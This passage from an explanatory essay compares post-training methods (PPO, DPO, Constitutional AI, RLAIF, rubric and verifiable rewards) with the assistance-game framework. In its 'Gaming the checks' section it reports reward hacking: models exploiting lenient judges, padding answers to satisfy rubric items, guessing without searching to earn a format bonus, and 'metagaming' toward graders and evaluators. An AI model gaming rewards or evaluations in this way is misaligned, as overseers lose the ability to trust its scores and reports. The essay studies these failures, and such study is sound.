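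Xu and colleagues found large differences between PPO and DPO in some experiments. The same 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time after training with PPO and 55.4% after DPO. Much of this gap came from a mismatch between the model's own responses and those in the data. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the dataset and then ran DPO only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the rate rose to 95.8%, but the responses were still less helpful than those of the PPO-trained model.

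A model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of difficult programming problems, and one trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%. The DPO model solved none and wrote a lot of meaningless code. This result is little evidence about learned reward models, since PPO's reward came from running the programs on tests.

The gap is small on more ordinary tasks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the methods by training the same 13-billion-parameter starting model with each on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

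### Old responses and new ones

PPO learns from responses that the current policy has just written. Ordinary DPO is offline, so it learns from responses collected before training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by varying how recently DPO's training responses had been generated. For math problems, a program checked the answers. For chat, an existing reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The paper also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

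All versions in the table started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The chat column gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Math problems solved | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on responses from the starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO on responses from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO on responses from the current model | 58.7% | 83.1% |
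| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the shortfall disappears when DPO trains on recent responses, so it is due more to the age of the responses than to the loss. Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better, since GRPO scored higher on another chat test with a different judge. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found that online methods performed better. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good ones.

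For chat, however, online DPO needs something to judge the new responses, and this experiment used a separate reward model. To improve training, researchers brought back the reward model that DPO had removed for simplicity.

### Why a reward model still helps

This is puzzling, because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Swamy and colleagues studied the question using a summarization task. They used the DPO loss throughout, and trained the reward model on the same comparisons and from the same starting model as the policy. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. The online version performed better than ordinary DPO, and a round of it also improved a policy that had already been through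 ordinary DPO, with no new human judgments.

They found the most support for the explanation that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding routes requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network may therefore learn to judge well from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write well. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO, then looks only for policies that the simple judge rates highly.

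Two of their tests support this. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't come just from having more pairs. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The evidence comes from one task, and the researchers don't claim to have ruled out every other cause.

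Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that DPO's implicit rewards generalize worse than those of an explicit reward model, even with the same data, loss and language model. They also rely more on superficial cues in the particular tokens of a response. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, constructed a case in which RLHF needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward. They also showed that either method can perform better, depending on how the reward model and the policy are misspecified.

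These are good reasons to keep a separate reward model, and they differ from the practical ones that persuaded companies to use one before 2022. But they don't count against assistance games. Online training gives the policy new responses to learn from but no new evidence about what people want, which an assistance game is designed to provide.

### DPO in recent training recipes

Lambert considers DPO and similar methods "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He says developers still use them widely because they are simple and allow quick tests of changes to the data, which often matters more than the algorithm. Recipes published since then are mostly for open models, so they don't show what the leading companies do.

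In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how three scores changed for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
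| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

This recipe's developers had found that training their model to imitate more responses from another model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They paired those responses with poorer ones and used DPO to train the model to prefer the better of each pair, which improved it. Here DPO is a way to teach skills. The comparisons didn't come from annotators choosing what they liked, so they carry little information about what any person wants.

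Two projects reused parts of this recipe and stopped at DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, and left reinforcement learning for later work. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also stopped at DPO when training a preliminary version of a model with a different architecture.

Other developers have dropped or skipped DPO. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes building a language model for a company's internal use. The developers tried DPO to make the model follow instructions more exactly, but the model's scores didn't improve and its answers became about 1.5 times as long, so they switched to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from supervised fine-tuning to that kind of reinforcement learning.

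Amazon's recipe has no DPO stage either, but it keeps RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and ending with RLHF, which is used to improve open-ended responses that no program can check. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. The developers put it last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and they wanted to limit how long the model trained against it.

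## AI feedback, written principles and verifiable rewards

Amazon's recipe ends with RLHF, but its developers collected no new human judgments for any stage. Since 2022, developers have increasingly replaced annotators' work, first with language models that follow written principles, then with checklists and programs that test whether an answer is correct. These methods are cheaper and faster than human annotation, and they also seem to take training further from an assistance game.

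### Replacing the annotator with a model

*Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method from 2022, replaced people's judgments about harm with AI feedback but kept their judgments about helpfulness. Its constitution was 16 short principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The first half of the method produces examples to imitate:

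1. A model trained with RLHF only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. Engineers pick a principle at random and prompt the model to criticize its answer in that light, then to rewrite it.
3. They repeat this until they have four revisions.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

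The second half is RLHF with a model in place of the human annotator. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a "feedback model" reads them along with one of the principles and chooses the less harmful. The reward model trains on the feedback model's probabilities, which carry more information than an annotator's choice because an annotator gives the same label whether they prefer response A slightly or strongly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference for A means a reward gap of about 0.85, and a 99% preference means about 4.6.

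Anthropic combined about 183,000 of these AI comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both. The new assistant also explained its objections instead of refusing to engage. This test slightly favors the new method, because the annotators who made the older harm labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while the workers in the test had instructions to mark them down. The new reward model could still be over-optimized. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to harmful prompts.

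In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI and human labels directly. They gave a language model instructions, a text and two numbered responses, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". Because models tend to favor a response because of its position, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these averages and used it to train a policy, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

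People preferred RLAIF's summaries to those of a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF, and had no preference between RLAIF and RLHF when comparing them directly. In conversations meant to provoke harm, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, so the scores didn't depend on labels of an older policy's responses. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the results to those of standard RLAIF with a labeling model of the same size.

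Liu and colleagues describe the change statistically, as replacing the probability that a person would prefer a response with the probability that a model would. The result depends on how well the two match. An AI judge may predict well what people in general would say, but its only information about a particular user is in the text it reads.

### Checklists

A judge that gives one overall score may reward length or confident style. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the judge a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria written for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and mistakes to avoid 0.9.

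Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A rubric might make it essential to mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, important to suggest checking with a pharmacist and optional to name an alternative. It might also list telling the person to stop taking the tablets as a mistake to avoid. A response that meets every criterion except the pharmacist suggestion earns 2.2 of the 2.9 available points, for a reward of 0.76.

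Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and tested it with criteria written by doctors. It scored 23.9% when the judge used no rubric in training, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, instead of adding up the points. However, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing, so these scores would not show whether the trained model had learned to exploit it. Rubrics have nonetheless become a standard way to train on tasks without checkable answers, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

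### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some answers, so they need no judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", keeps the RLHF objective, including the penalty for drifting, but replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. The training used about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems with known answers and the rest requests with constraints that a program could verify, such as a word limit. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school math from 84.3% to 87.6% but changed its average across all tests by only 0.4 points. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

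*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how much further this could go. Its developers used GRPO, with a program checking each answer in a group sampled for the same question. An answer's "advantage" is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three answers were correct, each would have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −1.5. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

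DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, without any supervised fine-tuning, and sampled 16 answers per question during training. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own work without being shown how.

Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, since the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. For the version it released as an assistant, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered test scores. It also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, and trained the helpfulness model on pairs judged by a language model. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because policies learned to exploit them in long training runs. For the same reason, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

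### A pipeline from September 2026

Chang and colleagues at Amazon used all of these kinds of reward in one pipeline.

| Stage | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing (the model imitates 9 million public examples) |
| Reasoning | A final answer or puzzle solution that a program accepts |
| Coding | Passing every selected test |
| Instruction following | Meeting every item on a rubric, as checked by a program or a model |
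| Using software tools | Leaving a simulated service in the right state |
| Working in a terminal | Passing the task's tests |
| Searching the web | A model's grade for the answer, compared with a known one |
| RLHF | The score from an existing reward model, with a penalty for length |

For the RLHF stage, the developers downloaded an open reward model and ran it on responses to 75,815 prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset. They trained on the dataset's prompts but not its annotators' choices, so any human judgment in this stage comes from the data the reward model's makers used. The developers found that this model couldn't reliably assess complicated instructions, which is one reason those instructions have a separate stage.

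The leading companies disclose much less. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company aims its post-training at the values in a written constitution and still pays crowd workers to choose between responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, says that the company's models learn to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, and mentions improvements to grading during that training. Neither card's account of training lists the stages or rewards, so we can't tell how closely they resemble Amazon's.

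### What remains of the assistance game

An assistance game needs a person who acts, preferences that the assistant can't observe, and an assistant that infers those preferences from the person's actions. The table shows what remains of each under AI feedback, written principles and verifiable rewards.

| Method | Who acts | What is hidden | Who infers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Researchers write principles, and annotators judge helpfulness | What the principles imply for a given response | The feedback model |
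| RLAIF | Researchers write a labeling prompt | Which response people would prefer | The labeling model |
| Rubrics | A person or model writes criteria | The criteria | The policy, from the prompt alone |
| Verifiable rewards | Someone writes a problem and a check | Nothing, if the problem is complete | Nobody, or the policy from the prompt alone |

On this evidence, each method moves further from assistance games. In ordinary RLHF, a person reacts to what the model wrote. With AI feedback, people contribute only at the start, by writing principles or instructions, and a model then supplies the feedback. With verifiable rewards, people may specify only a check that a number is right. In all three methods, the policy never chooses an action in order to find out what someone wants.

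The counterargument is that many tasks leave the assistant nothing to learn about the user's goal. Someone who asks for the hundredth prime number has stated the whole goal. In assistance-game terms, θ is known from the start, so the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and separating reward learning from action loses nothing.

The check can represent what the user wants even when the request is incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed using hidden tests as θ for a programming assistant, and Amazon's coding stage already has tests that the policy can't see. A rubric can serve the same purpose for a medical question. These rewards may be closer to the definition of θ than an RLHF reward model is, because each is specific to a particular task.

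But under the definition, the assistant must also get a second chance to act. In the group of four, the request could have been to sort a customer list without saying by what. Three of the samples are programs, one of which passes the tests. The fourth asks whether to sort by name or by date. It contains no program, so it fails and gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the two wrong guesses. Training makes the question less likely even if answering it would have led to the right program every time. Developers would have to credit the question for the program that followed, as multi-turn training does.

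The choice of training tasks probably adds to the problem. Chang and colleagues kept a coding problem only if another model had solved it at least once, and they also dropped reasoning problems that their own model never solved. This filtering removes broken problems, but it also tends to remove requests that nobody could satisfy without asking the user for more information.

Their instruction-following stage is closer to an assistance game. A model plays a user who adds requirements and changes earlier ones, and the rubric might include avoiding shellfish because the user mentioned an allergy several messages before. This stage raised the score on a test of such conversations from 31.1% to 55.8%. The policy learned to use what the user had revealed, but training covered only the last reply in each conversation, so the policy could not learn which questions to ask earlier.

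### Gaming the checks

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He also considered the risk of an AI takeover within three years to be high. That forecast is his own judgment, but recent experiments support his claim about grading.

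In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one judge and checked the results with three stronger ones. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. The training judge typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, assumed something the response hadn't stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. On a separate medical test, the trained model's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

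GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the original rubric experiment, so some of the improvement there may not have been real. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a good deal, keeping the rejected share between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the stronger policy's responses to the original model's, but judges who didn't see it preferred the original's. The trained responses covered more points but were less accurate, less relevant and longer. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues included optional items in their rubrics, their model began to write long, repetitive responses that would satisfy as many items as possible. They got shorter responses by limiting the rubrics to what a response must do.

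*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. The method in *Rubric Dropout* makes the bias harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 7%, a useful but modest gain.

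Programs are harder to fool than judges, but they check only what someone thought to check. Amazon's developers gave their search model a small bonus for putting its answer in the right format, and it learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool uses. A model can still search twice and then answer from memory, so the developers read transcripts to look for this. *Tulu 3* also reports over-optimization with verifiable rewards. Average scores across other tests tended to fall as the model drifted further from its starting point.

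A model's written reasoning can also turn to how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI now measures as "metagaming". OpenAI puts cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to show in a separate category. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that models already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Such a model infers a hidden reward from clues, as a player in an assistance game does, but it infers the grader's reward rather than the user's.

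In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Training in an assistance game wouldn't avoid the problem, since a policy can exploit hidden tests too.

### Instructions for the deployed assistant

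Shah has a different answer to the objection that these methods leave out the person. He thinks assistance games are best understood as an account of how a system should behave once people are using it. He is less sure what they imply about training, when there is usually no person present. On this view, a model could learn arithmetic from an answer key and still treat a user's messages as evidence about what that user wants.

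The standards that companies now publish describe such an assistant in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses in training, is much longer than the 16 principles of 2022 and mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it recommends. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. During long tasks, much like Shah's pie-baking robot, Claude should look for ways to ask a person questions without stopping work, and should be especially careful before doing anything destructive.

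In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. In versions from 2025, OpenAI suggested that a model given an easy request with some details missing should usually attempt it and mention what further information would help. That is sensible for a chat reply, but less so for an agent about to delete someone's files.

Neither document defines an assistance game. Both companies want their models to follow rules that a particular user may not agree with, so what the user wants is only part of the goal. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid undermining human oversight, and to put this ahead of its other aims, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Unlike a player in an assistance game, Claude is meant to defer in this way even when it is confident.

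Evidence is mixed on whether such instructions produce the intended behavior. Rewriting the principles in *Constitutional AI* to discourage accusatory responses seemed to make the assistant less accusatory, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples. Their stronger evidence concerns harmlessness and doesn't show that a model will notice when a request is unclear. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, few of the additional questions were clarifying ones.

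For current models, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following the constitution in an automated audit. The same evaluation found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Those cases concerned facts, but an assistant that hides its uncertainty about facts may well also hide its uncertainty about what users want. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within the scope a user has authorized, but cautions that such results are limited evidence because models may be aware of being tested. Neither finding separates the effect of the written document from other changes in training. To measure that effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without the passages on unclear requests, then count how often each version asked a question whose answer changed what it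 did.
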